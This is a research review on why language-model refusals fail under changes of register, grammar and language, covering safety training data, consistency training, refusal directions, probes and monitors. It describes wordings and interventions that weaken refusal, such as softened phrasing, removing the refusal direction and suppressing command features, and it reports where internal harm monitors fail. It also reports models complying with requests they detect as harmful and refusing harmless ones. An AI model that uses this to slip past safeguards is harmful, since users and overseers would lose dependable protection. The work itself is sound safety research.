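| Gemma 3 12B, news | +1.6 | −6.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, legal | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

Matched examples left every model safer than before the training, and they worked better than ordinary safety examples in all six cases. The advantage was largest in Qwen, the smallest model. Training Llama on real instruction collections with many styles left less room for improvement. In that setting, matched examples reduced harmful compliance by about 5 points, while ordinary safety examples reduced it by 1 to 4 points.

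The remedy had only a small effect on answer quality. Xiao and colleagues measured quality by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests in the trained style. Averaged over six styles, Llama's score rose by 8.9 points with matched examples and 9.4 with ordinary ones. Adding more safety examples further reduced harmful compliance but also lowered quality. This measure is a weak test of over-refusal, because few ordinary requests look harmful.

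Most of the benefit was limited to the matched style. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on news or legal documents, average harmful compliance across six styles was less than 1 point lower with style-matched safety examples than with ordinary ones. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which styles to cover.

A linguist's list of registers may not be the most efficient guide to choosing safety examples. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, found that families of adversarial prompts with very different wording often had similar internal representations in a model. Safety examples chosen to cover those representations gave more protection per example than those chosen for varied wording. Some differences in register may have little effect on how a model represents a request, and examples added to cover them would be wasted.

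### Safety examples that resemble later training data

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning weakens refusal more when the new data resembles the earlier safety examples.

Researchers trained Llama 2 models on ordinary instructions and a set of safety examples. For each model, they chose the safety examples most similar to a later task, the least similar, or a random selection. They measured similarity with embeddings, which don't separate register from topic. They then trained each model on the later task and tested its refusals.

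The largest difference was about 10 percentage points, in a 13-billion-parameter model trained to summarise chat conversations. It gave harmful answers to 80.3% of test requests when its earlier safety examples were similar to that task's data, and 70.0% when they were dissimilar. However, models trained on similar examples were already less safe before the later task, with an average rate of 16.7% against 10.3%, so later training accounts for only part of the difference. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 39.0% with similar examples and 35.7% with dissimilar ones. In one test on openly harmful training data, the model with dissimilar examples gave harmful answers more often.

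This seems to contradict SafeStyle, where similar safety examples helped, but the difference is probably due to timing. SafeStyle adds safety examples to the new data, so the model learns to refuse while it learns to follow instructions in the same style. In the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, the safety examples came first, so later training on similar material could overwrite what the model had learned from them.

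Adding safety examples during the later training also had a much larger effect than choosing dissimilar ones beforehand. When the smaller model had earlier been trained on the similar safety examples, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the chat summaries cut its rate from 39.0% to 4.3%. With dissimilar earlier examples, the rate fell to 2.0%, so similarity still made a small difference.

### Training a model to respond consistently

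A different approach is to teach the model that wording shouldn't change its decision. In consistency training, the model's own answer to a plain request becomes the target for a reworded version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this in three steps:

1. The model answers the plain request *x*, producing an answer *y*, which for a harmful request should be a refusal.
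2. The researchers pair *y* with a second version of the request, *x*′, which keeps the request but adds text that had made the model comply.
3. Training makes *y* more likely as the answer to *x*′, by minimising −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁, *x*′), where *yₜ* is the answer's *t*th token.

Adding text from deliberate attempts to defeat refusal reduced harmful compliance in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. Because the text came from deliberate attempts, the result doesn't show that the method would work for ordinary changes of register.

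The model also refused more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues compared the method with a milder version that makes the model's internal activity, instead of its answers, similar for the two requests. The table averages each measure over two test sets:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |

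The rates for harmless requests are based on only 191 requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they left such requests out to compare the methods in isolation.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that matching fixed answers could also damage other abilities. After such training, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. In their alternative, the model writes its own answer to the reworded request. A frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token of that answer, and training moves the model's token probabilities closer to the copy's. Both methods nearly eliminated harmful answers on the standard test, but the new one preserved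 much more of gpt-oss-20b's ability and caused less over-refusal. The new method requires more computing power because the model must write new answers throughout training.

Consistency training relies on the model already handling the plain request well. If the model complies with a harmful request in plain English, the training could teach it to comply in every register. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only cases where the model had refused the plain version. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the method can reinforce a model's existing bad behaviour.

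The study that comes closest to testing everyday rewording used safety classifiers, also called guard models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training them to label all paraphrases of a text alike made their labels much more stable. Accuracy on standard safety tests improved in most cases and didn't fall in the others. The paper recommends further tests on paraphrases written by people.

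### The effect on harmless requests

Safety examples can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) found that models sometimes accept one phrasing of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase, and that overall refusal rates can hide this inconsistency.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced some of these mistakes to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A model trained to refuse help with a fraudulent advertisement, for instance, may also learn to refuse help with a legitimate one. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each training request, then rephrase what remained at three increasing distances from the original.

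They gave these harmless requests to a Llama 3 model that almost never refused before the safety training. After the training, it refused 71% of the requests closest to the safety data, 71% at the first level of rephrasing, 64% at the second and 45% at the third. Refusal weakened with distance from the safety data, as the hypothesis predicts, although the requests were harmless. The most distant versions also left out specific objects and actions, so they differed in content as well as wording.

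Xue and colleagues then used the harmless remainders as training examples, each paired with a helpful answer. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 general instructions, using the same safety examples in both cases:

| Measure, Llama 3 model | Before safety training | With general instructions | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
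| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented most of the absurd refusals but also led to a few more harmful answers, and the model still refused over half of the look-alikes. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so in the last row any answer without such a phrase counts as compliance, whether or not it was harmful.

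## What changes inside a model when the wording changes?

The retraining experiment shows that safety examples affect which wordings a model refuses, but it doesn't show how refusal fails. A model might fail to detect the harm in a reworded request, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in an open model's internal activity. Klerings and colleagues concluded from such tests that models still detect harm in unfamiliar grammar. Other work from 2026 makes it doubtful that this explains refusal failures in general.

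### Hidden states and probes

For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer of the model updates. A hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the hidden states from the request's last token onward can reflect the whole request. A few fixed tokens then mark the end of the user's turn, and the model begins its answer after them.

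A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states. One simple kind, the centroid probe, averages the hidden states of known harmful requests and of known harmless ones. It scores a new request with hidden state *h* by

*s* = cos(*h*, μ_harmful) − cos(*h*, μ_harmless)

where each μ is one of the averages and cos is cosine similarity, or 1 minus the cosine distance. A request with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.1, and any score of at least 0 counts as harmful. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information about harm. It doesn't show that the model uses that information.

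### The refusal direction

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction, *r* = μ_harmful − μ_harmless. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues calculated such directions for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and kept the one that most affected refusal in each model. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed this direction from the models' hidden states. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

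Researchers still use the direction to measure how closely a question's hidden state points towards refusal, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). But later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, described in *Minionese* (2026), challenges the idea of a single direction. They found families of directions that can each control refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to do things the model can't do, and to answer incomplete questions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening almost any of them had much the same effect of increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or expressing confusion.

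Removing a direction calculated from one kind of refusal usually left intact most refusals of a mixed set of requests. Removing one calculated from all 11 kinds together eliminated between 70% and 87% of them. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core but also have specialised parts. The single direction is therefore a useful summary of refusal but leaves out some of the mechanism.

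### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

The 2024 method finds a direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this direction could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, hidden states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last fixed token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

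Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same shift makes models refuse harmless requests. So a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful. Some prompts designed to defeat refusal weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong, so models also seemed to comply with requests they still judged harmful.

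Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked this distinction in 15 open models. They took requests that one model refused and another answered, and tested whether each model's score tracked whether that model refused. Their statistic is 0 for a score that is the same in every model. It was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the answer, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. The score at the end of the request therefore mostly reflects a judgement of the request, while the score just before the answer largely reflects how the model is about to respond.

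### Two tests of grammatical form

Klerings and colleagues used a centroid probe to find out whether models detect harm in unfamiliar grammar. They trained it on 70% of their commands, both harmful ones and harmless look-alikes, and tested it on the remaining 30% in all eight grammatical forms. The probe was about 70% accurate in every form, although the models complied with harmful requests much more often in some forms than in others. They inferred that models detect harm equally well in every form and that something else must weaken refusal.

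Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside Gemma 2 2B when the wording changes. A model's hidden state mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild that state from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to concepts a person can name. The researchers looked for features in the early layers that would strengthen the refusal signal and were more active in commands than in conditionals. The most effective one had the automatic label "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

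The model had given harmful answers to 97 requests in the seven other forms. With the feature strengthened, it refused all 97. It also refused between 49% and 66% of the harmless look-alikes that it had previously answered, depending on the form. Three randomly chosen features, strengthened by the same amount, made the model refuse only 18% of the harmful requests on average.

Suppressing the feature had a weaker effect. The model complied with 23% of the harmful commands it had previously refused, and produced harmful content for only 8%. Instruction-related features in two larger models showed a similar pattern. Strengthening them restored refusal for 97% of the harmful requests in Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B, while suppressing them made the models comply with 23% and 3% of the requests they had refused, respectively.

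Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on harm and command form together. As a simplified example, suppose that phrasing a request as a command adds 2 points to its harm signal and that the model refuses at 4 points or more.

| Request | Harm signal | As a command | As a conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | 5 | 7, refused | 5, refused |
| Less obviously harmful | 3 | 5, refused | 3, answered |
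| Harmless look-alike | 2 | 4, refused | 2, answered |
| Everyday | 0 | 2, answered | 0, answered |

This would explain why strengthening the feature affected look-alikes as well as harmful requests, and why suppressing it often failed to stop refusal.

The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the feature for strengthening the refusal signal, then set its strength high enough to push that signal past the level typical of refused requests. They did not choose the random features this way. A stricter control would use features that raise the refusal signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar.

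The experiment shows that a feature associated with commands can influence refusal, but not that this feature explains most of the effect of rewording a command. In this model, rewriting commands as conditionals produced 24 harmful answers per 100 requests, while suppressing the feature produced 8. On that rough comparison, the feature accounts for about a third of the effect. Its label is also approximate, and it may respond to directness in general as well as to grammar.

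### What 70% accuracy can support

The harmless requests resembled the harmful ones, and guessing would have been right half the time, so the probe's accuracy of 70% is evidence that hidden states carry some information about harm in every form. But each test set had only 60 requests, which gives a margin of error of about ±12 points for a single split, so the test could have missed modest differences between forms.

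Gemma 2 2B's own behaviour separated harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately than the probe did. If we treat each refusal as classifying the request as harmful, the published counts show that the model was right for 83% to 91% of requests, depending on the form. Because the probe was less accurate, it can't show that the model's internal representation of harm was better than its decisions.

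Overall accuracy can also hide a change in what the probe gets wrong. Suppose the probe flags 21 of 30 harmful commands and 9 of 30 harmless ones. It is right 42 times out of 60, or 70%. If the same requests are reworded as conditionals and it flags only 15 of the harmful ones and 3 of the harmless ones, it is still right 42 times, but it now misses half of the harmful requests. A direct test would check whether harm scores fell for just the requests that the model refused as commands but answered as conditionals.

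Mishra and colleagues tested the same formula on 2,248 reworded requests. They read hidden states at the last token of the request, whereas Klerings and colleagues averaged them over all tokens. The usual measure for such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On requests like those in its training data, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.998. On the reworded ones it was 0.62, or 0.65 with 20 times as much training data. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.75. More elaborate probes reached 0.81, the same as a classifier that used only the text.

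Mishra and colleagues also set the simple probe to flag as many harmless requests as each model refused. It then caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. When requests were wrapped in a persuasive argument, however, the models refused only 5%, and most of the probes caught more, up to 26%. Some models may therefore detect harm in such requests and answer anyway, though only in a minority of cases.

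### When the harm signal itself falls

Karne provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models detect harm but fail to act on it. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and recorded the harm signal in Gemma 4 31B. The signal weakened as the wording became less explicit. For the 344 requests the model refused when blunt and answered when softer, it fell by 3.8 standard deviations, measured on the scale of ordinary harmless prompts. At every level, the signal was much weaker for requests the model answered than for those it refused. For 86% of the 344, two independent graders rated at least one answer harmful by the standard of the original request, so the softer requests weren't simply milder.

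Karne also ran a causal test on Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. It flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Shifting its hidden states from indirect toward blunt wording, by the average difference between the two, raised this to 100% without changing the text. A random shift of the same size had no effect. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the rate to 96%, so the classifier was treating bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

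Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding text known to weaken refusal raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%, while the AUROC of an internal harm score fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 altered harmful requests, the score's AUROC for predicting which ones would get a harmful answer was 0.220. This means that requests that got a harmful answer had lower harm scores than requests that didn't in 78% of pairs.

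A filter based on this score would mostly block requests that would have failed anyway. The ranking makes sense, though, if a weaker harm signal makes refusal less likely. There were only 27 successes, and automated judges labelled them. The reversal also disappeared in Mistral, which complied with most of the plain requests too.

These results don't rule out Klerings and colleagues' conclusion about grammar. Turning a command into a conditional may keep the words that reveal harm, while indirect wording removes or softens them, so refusal could fail at different stages for different rewordings. But the claim that models detect the harm in requests they answer needs evidence from those requests, which the 70% figure doesn't provide.

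### Can internal features predict failure?

Hidden states can predict failures better when researchers train the probe on outcomes instead of harm labels. Luo and colleagues did this with the same internal measurements and got an AUROC of 0.930. The AUROC fell to 0.875 for a kind of added text the probe hadn't seen, and to 0.725 on a separate collection of prompts.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran a harder version of this test with five models and 10,800 attempts to defeat refusal. Their probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed with at least 70% accuracy for kinds of attempt in the probes' training data, and over 80% in three models. For new kinds, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. They conclude that different kinds of attempt succeed through different features. If ordinary changes of register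 work the same way, a predictor trained on legal wording may fail on chat wording.

Small surface changes can also disturb a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo sharply changes the hidden state at that token, and that the effect fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads only the misspelled token can fail, while one that reads a slightly later token still works. This is a particular concern in chat, where typos are common and a change in an internal score may reflect a misspelled last word.

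### What this means for register distance

A distance calculated from all grammatical features gives each one equal weight, but refusal may depend on only a few. Suppose one wording differs from the safety data by one standard deviation on each of ten features that don't affect refusal, so its straight-line distance is √10, or about 3.2. Another wording differs by two standard deviations on a single feature that does affect refusal, so its distance is 2. The second wording makes refusal fail even though it is closer to the safety data.

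A measure of register may not include the feature the model responds to. Biber's 67 features don't include imperatives, so they would reflect the loss of a command only through what replaces it, such as an "if" clause or a nominalisation. Explicitness is harder to capture, because two requests can have the same grammar and differ only in how plainly they name the harm.

Weighting each feature by its effect on refusal would help, but researchers would have to estimate the weights from refusal failures. The measure would then be a trained predictor instead of a pure distance, and researchers would need to test it on registers they hadn't used to set the weights.

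## Does distance from training data predict which shifts break refusal?

Nobody knows yet. No published study appears to have measured how far reworded requests are from a model's own safety training data and checked whether that distance predicts refusal. Related results suggest that gaps in training data cause many of the failures, but that distance from the safety data alone would often misrank which wordings are most likely to break refusal.

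### The closest existing tests

*Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests a similar idea for languages, that safety gets worse as they get further from English. It compares its own results in Indian languages with another team's results in European ones, and refusal was far weaker in the Indian languages. But the study doesn't calculate how far each language is from English. It also used different models from the other team's, which were smaller and less safe even in English, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of the model. The paper describes the comparison as conceptual and leaves a controlled version to future work.

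Two other studies looked for closeness inside models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified internal pathways that support refusal both in high-resource languages and in others. Models were safer in languages that shared more pathways with the high-resource ones, and disabling those pathways reduced safety more in these languages. This is good evidence that some kind of closeness matters. But a developer can't tell from the text of a request how many pathways its language shares, and a language may share more of them simply because the model understands it better.

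*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that literal and culturally adapted requests in the same language had very similar internal representations, but that these were only weakly linked to the representations involved in English safety. The study describes this evidence as correlational.

Xiao and colleagues came closest to a text-based measure of distance by counting two-word sequences in the OLMo models' instruction data, but they didn't measure distance from the safety data.

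### Results that fit and results that don't

Some known results are what the distance hypothesis would lead us to expect:

- Safety examples in varied grammar cut one model's failures on conditionals from 85% to 8%, as Klerings and colleagues found.
- Safety examples in the style of new training data protected refusal better than ordinary ones did.
- Harmful compliance in African languages tended to rise as the amount of available text fell.
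- Preference training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones, according to earlier work that *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites.
- One model's mistaken refusals of harmless requests became rarer as the requests moved away from its safety examples.

Others fit badly:

- A model whose safety examples were all commands still refused nearly all harmful statements.
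- A model whose safety examples had varied grammar failed most often on commands, a form those examples included.
- Models gave fewer harmful answers in colloquial Bengali than in formal Bengali.
- Translation into classical Chinese, Shanghainese or Cantonese left harmful compliance at 8% or less.
- Angry wording weakened refusal much less than fearful wording, though neither resembles a neutral request.
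- English paraphrases and indirect questions produced no significant rise in harmful answers in five models.

Measuring the distances might show that some of these cases fit the hypothesis. Perhaps statements are close to commands, or colloquial Bengali is closer to the safety data than news prose is. But without measurements, someone could explain almost any result by deciding afterwards which wording was more distant.

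The results that fit the distance prediction mostly come from studies that change the training data and keep the wording of requests fixed. Those that don't fit mostly come from comparing different wordings in the same model. Calderon and colleagues distinguish source drop, the fall in a model's performance from its training domain to a new one, from target drop, the gap on the new domain between that model and one trained there. Only target drop keeps the test domain fixed, so only it separates the effect of the mismatch from any difference in difficulty.

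The retrained Llama copies give rough estimates of both drops. In the copy that saw only commands as safety examples, harmful conditionals succeeded 85% of the time and harmful commands never did, a source drop of 85 points. In the copy with varied examples, conditionals succeeded 8% of the time, so the target drop is 77 points. The source and target drops are 38 and 28 points for present-tense questions, and 5 and −2 points for statements. Wherever failures rose substantially in this model, mismatch accounts for most of the rise. The estimates are rough because the second copy saw safety examples in every form, not just the one being tested.

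A distance measure should predict target drops better than source drops, but ordinary safety tests reveal only the source drop.

### A crude test in Bengali

In the Bengali study, Islam and colleagues measured the share of Latin letters in each prompt, which shows roughly how much English it contains. Safety training data are mostly in English, so if models refuse more reliably when a prompt is closer to those data, prompts with more Latin script should get fewer harmful answers.

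| Condition | Median Latin-script share | Loose harmful compliance | Strict harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Bengali | 2.9% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Colloquial Bengali | 7.9% | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Institutional Bengali | 18.1% | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Ranking the registers by their share of Latin script doesn't correctly predict the order of their loose rates. If less Latin script meant more failures, formal Bengali would fit, since it has the least Latin script and the highest loose rate. But institutional Bengali has more than twice as much Latin script as colloquial Bengali, and its loose rate is 10 points higher.

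Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number. It ranks the conditions on each measure and compares the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a condition's two ranks and *n* is the number of conditions. From lowest to highest, the ranks for script share are 1, 2 and 3, and those for loose compliance are 3, 1 and 2. The differences are −2, 1 and 1, so Σ*d*² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The hypothesis predicts −1. With the strict rate, ρ is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. Neither value means much, because even a perfect −1 would occur by chance one time in six with only three conditions.

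Adding the two English conditions, which are entirely in Latin script, gives −0.36 for the loose rate and +0.87 for the strict rate. The strict-rate figure is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, probably because models can supply more specifics in English.

The pattern across individual prompts is also the opposite of what distance from training data would predict. Within formal Bengali, prompts with more Latin script got slightly more unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.08), and the link was stronger within institutional Bengali (0.25). In a regression that controlled for the model and the condition, Latin script had an odds ratio of 1.75 (above 1 means unsafe answers are more likely). Islam and colleagues think that institutional prompts weaken refusal partly by using English for the technical core of the request. English terms could also make a request easier for the model to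 understand.

Script share is a very crude measure. It reflects borrowed terms and the names of organisations, but not grammar. It also can't distinguish closeness to English safety data from closeness to English instruction data, and the two should have opposite effects.

### Relative distance

Relative distance is an attempt to deal with that problem. If *S* is a model's safety training data, *I* is its instruction data and *a* is a wording, then

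*r*(*a*) = *d*(*a*, *S*) − *d*(*a*, *I*)

A positive value means the wording is closer to requests the model learned to carry out than to requests it learned to refuse. The proposal is that harmful compliance rises with *r*, but no published study has tested this.

The reason to expect an improvement is that training teaches the model two responses, and a new wording can resemble the examples of either. Suppose that the wordings in each dataset cluster around their own average in a bell-shaped distribution, with the same spread in both. Using Mahalanobis distance, the odds that a wording came from the safety data are then

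(*n*ₛ / *n*ᵢ) × exp{½[*d*(*a*, *I*)² − *d*(*a*, *S*)²]}

where *n*ₛ and *n*ᵢ are the numbers of safety and instruction examples. Say there are nine times as many instructions as safety examples, and take two wordings that are both 3 units from the safety data. If one is 2 units from the instruction data, the odds are e^(−2.5) / 9, a probability of about 1%. If the other is 4 units from it, the odds are e^(3.5) / 9, a probability of about 79%. Distance from the safety data is the same for both wordings, yet one looks like an ordinary instruction and the other like something to refuse.

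This calculation covers only the wording. A real model's response also depends on the request's purpose, so 79% is not a predicted refusal rate. The formula also uses squared distances, so describing it in terms of relative distance is a simplification.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that models can rely more on a familiar sentence pattern than on meaning. They trained OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas and gave each area its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern borrowed from another area. When they replaced a key word with its opposite and kept the usual pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. They also report that links between grammar and subject matter can weaken refusal.

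The experiment deliberately made the link between pattern and subject unusually strong, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Still, a model could learn, in the same way, to associate a certain kind of wording with harmless tasks.

The odds formula can still give probabilities near 0 or 1 for wordings that are far from both datasets, even though the model has hardly any relevant training on them. Relative distance is also noisy. If each distance has an independent error of 0.3 units, their difference has an error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, which may be larger than the difference itself when the two datasets have similar grammar. It is therefore safer to estimate the effects of the two distances separately first.

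### Rival predictors

Even if distance does correlate with refusal failure, something else might predict it better or more cheaply.

| Predictor | When harmful answers should be common | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The model finds the wording improbable | The model's token probabilities |
| Embedding distance | The request's embedding is far from those of the safety examples | An embedding model and safety examples |
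| Comprehension | The model understands the wording well enough to help | Harmless questions in the same wording |
| Implied task | The wording suggests a legitimate job | Human ratings of the apparent purpose |
| Record on other prompts | The model has answered other harmful requests | Some of the model's past answers |

Perplexity and embedding similarity are easy to calculate, but evidence from harmless requests is discouraging. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* tested models on 2,000 harmless prompts and five rewordings of each, some of which changed the register. Every rewording needed an embedding similarity of at least 0.60 to its original. Models still accepted some prompts and refused close paraphrases of them.

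The refusal rate on this collection ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. An embedding from a separate model gives each prompt the same position whichever chatbot receives it, so it can't explain that difference. A register distance that uses one reference corpus for every model can't explain it either.

The study also combines perplexity with changes in token embeddings and token probabilities into a single score. The score compares a refused prompt with its nearest accepted neighbours, so calculating it requires knowing which prompts the model refused. It therefore describes inconsistency after the fact and would need changes to be used for prediction.

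How well a model comprehends a request should predict where harmful compliance is possible, but it is less clear whether it also predicts refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. Its results suggest that weak recognition of harm could also contribute, because in all three models tested, the harmful prompts that an intervention failed to fix were closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless than those it fixed.

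In the Bengali study, Islam and colleagues gave the prompts, without any answers, to two safety classifiers. Llama Guard 4 flagged 96.6% of the formal prompts and 88.9% of the colloquial ones, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.1% and 82.5%. The classifiers therefore recognised harm at least as easily in formal Bengali, where chatbots gave more harmful answers. The chatbots may differ from the classifiers, but difficulty in recognising harm is unlikely to explain why they did worse in formal Bengali.

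The task a request implies is probably the strongest alternative to distance from training data as an explanation for differences between registers. It could explain the formal Bengali result, the difference between fearful and angry wording, and the high refusal rates when users asked whether an act of misconduct was acceptable.

In a related study of over-refusal, the effect of a prompt's wording depended on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models more often refused to judge whether a text was offensive when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer, with Llama 2 13B refusing 74% of the time. The same changes to the prompt made almost no difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

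A prompt's implied task is hard to measure, however, because someone who already knows that the prompt succeeded can nearly always find a legitimate purpose in it. The ratings would have to come from people who hadn't seen the models' answers.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested whether a few of a model's answers can be used to predict how safe it is overall, using data from 79 models and 2,622 prompts. They used embeddings of the answers to place models that answered similarly close together, then predicted each model's harmful compliance rate from the rates of the models near it.

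They compared this with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty. Here it estimates each model's susceptibility and each prompt's difficulty. With only five prompts per model, the Rasch method was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the map and the tested model's failure rate on those five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points.

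With 50 prompts, combining the map with the failure rate was also very good at identifying the most susceptible quarter of models, scoring 0.94 where guessing would score about 0.25. Harmless prompts worked about as well as prompts from a typical category of harm, so much of what the method detects is a model's general way of answering. Most of these results count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, although a judge model ranked the models similarly.

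The Rasch method predicts which models will fail, while the distance hypothesis is about which wordings will make them fail. The two could be complementary, because the Rasch method can't estimate a new prompt's difficulty until some models have answered it, and distance might estimate it from the text alone.

A measure of distance should at least predict refusal failures better than the length and complexity of the text, which are weak predictors. Xiao and colleagues compared requests with and without their instruction patterns and found that the rise in harmful compliance had a correlation of 0.129 with the length of the pattern and 0.078 with the change in readability. These correlations are statistically significant because there were 2,134 requests, but they account for only 1.7% and 0.6% of the variation.

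*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at harmless requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate. The requests that models wrongly refused were much like the rest in length, number of clauses and grammatical complexity. A measure of register distance that mostly tracked these features would therefore also be a poor predictor of these refusals.

### A study that could decide

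A direct test is possible with existing tools. It requires models with open training data, such as Olmo 3, Tulu 3 and Apertus, plus 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes. Writing each request in 30 registers, without changing the information requested, and testing two sizes of each of the three models would produce 36,000 answers.

Single prompts are too short for a stable register score, so the researchers would pool the prompts in each register and calculate one distance from each register to each training set. They should choose the distance measure in advance, because trying five measures with three reference corpora would mean running 15 tests. If the tests were independent, there would be up to a 54% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level.

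#### The regression

The natural analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression. It is logistic because the outcome is yes or no, and mixed because it contains both effects of interest and random variation between groups, such as requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* is a precedent, since it used logistic regression to estimate how much different features of a prompt contribute to mistaken refusals. Let *p* be the probability that model *m* gives a harmful answer to request *i* in register *r*. Then

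log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = αₘ + β₁*D*ᵣₘ + β₂*E*ᵣₘ + β₃*C*ᵣₘ + β₄*T*ᵣ + β₅*L*ᵢᵣ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵣ + *w*ᵣₘ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] | The log odds of a harmful answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability |
| αₘ | The model's general tendency to give harmful answers |
| *D*ᵣₘ | The register's distance from the model's safety data |
| *E*ᵣₘ | The register's distance from the model's instruction data |
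| *C*ᵣₘ | Comprehension: the model's score on harmless questions in that register |
| *T*ᵣ | How legitimate the implied task looks to people who haven't seen the answers |
| *L*ᵢᵣ | The length of the prompt |
| *u*ᵢ | How easy the request is to refuse in any wording |
| *v*ᵣ | Anything else about the register that affects all the models |
| *w*ᵣₘ | Anything else about how that model responds to that register |

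The β terms are the effects to estimate, and the last three terms are random effects with an average of zero. Without *v*ᵣ, *w*ᵣₘ and the β terms, this is essentially the Rasch model, with requests in place of exam questions.

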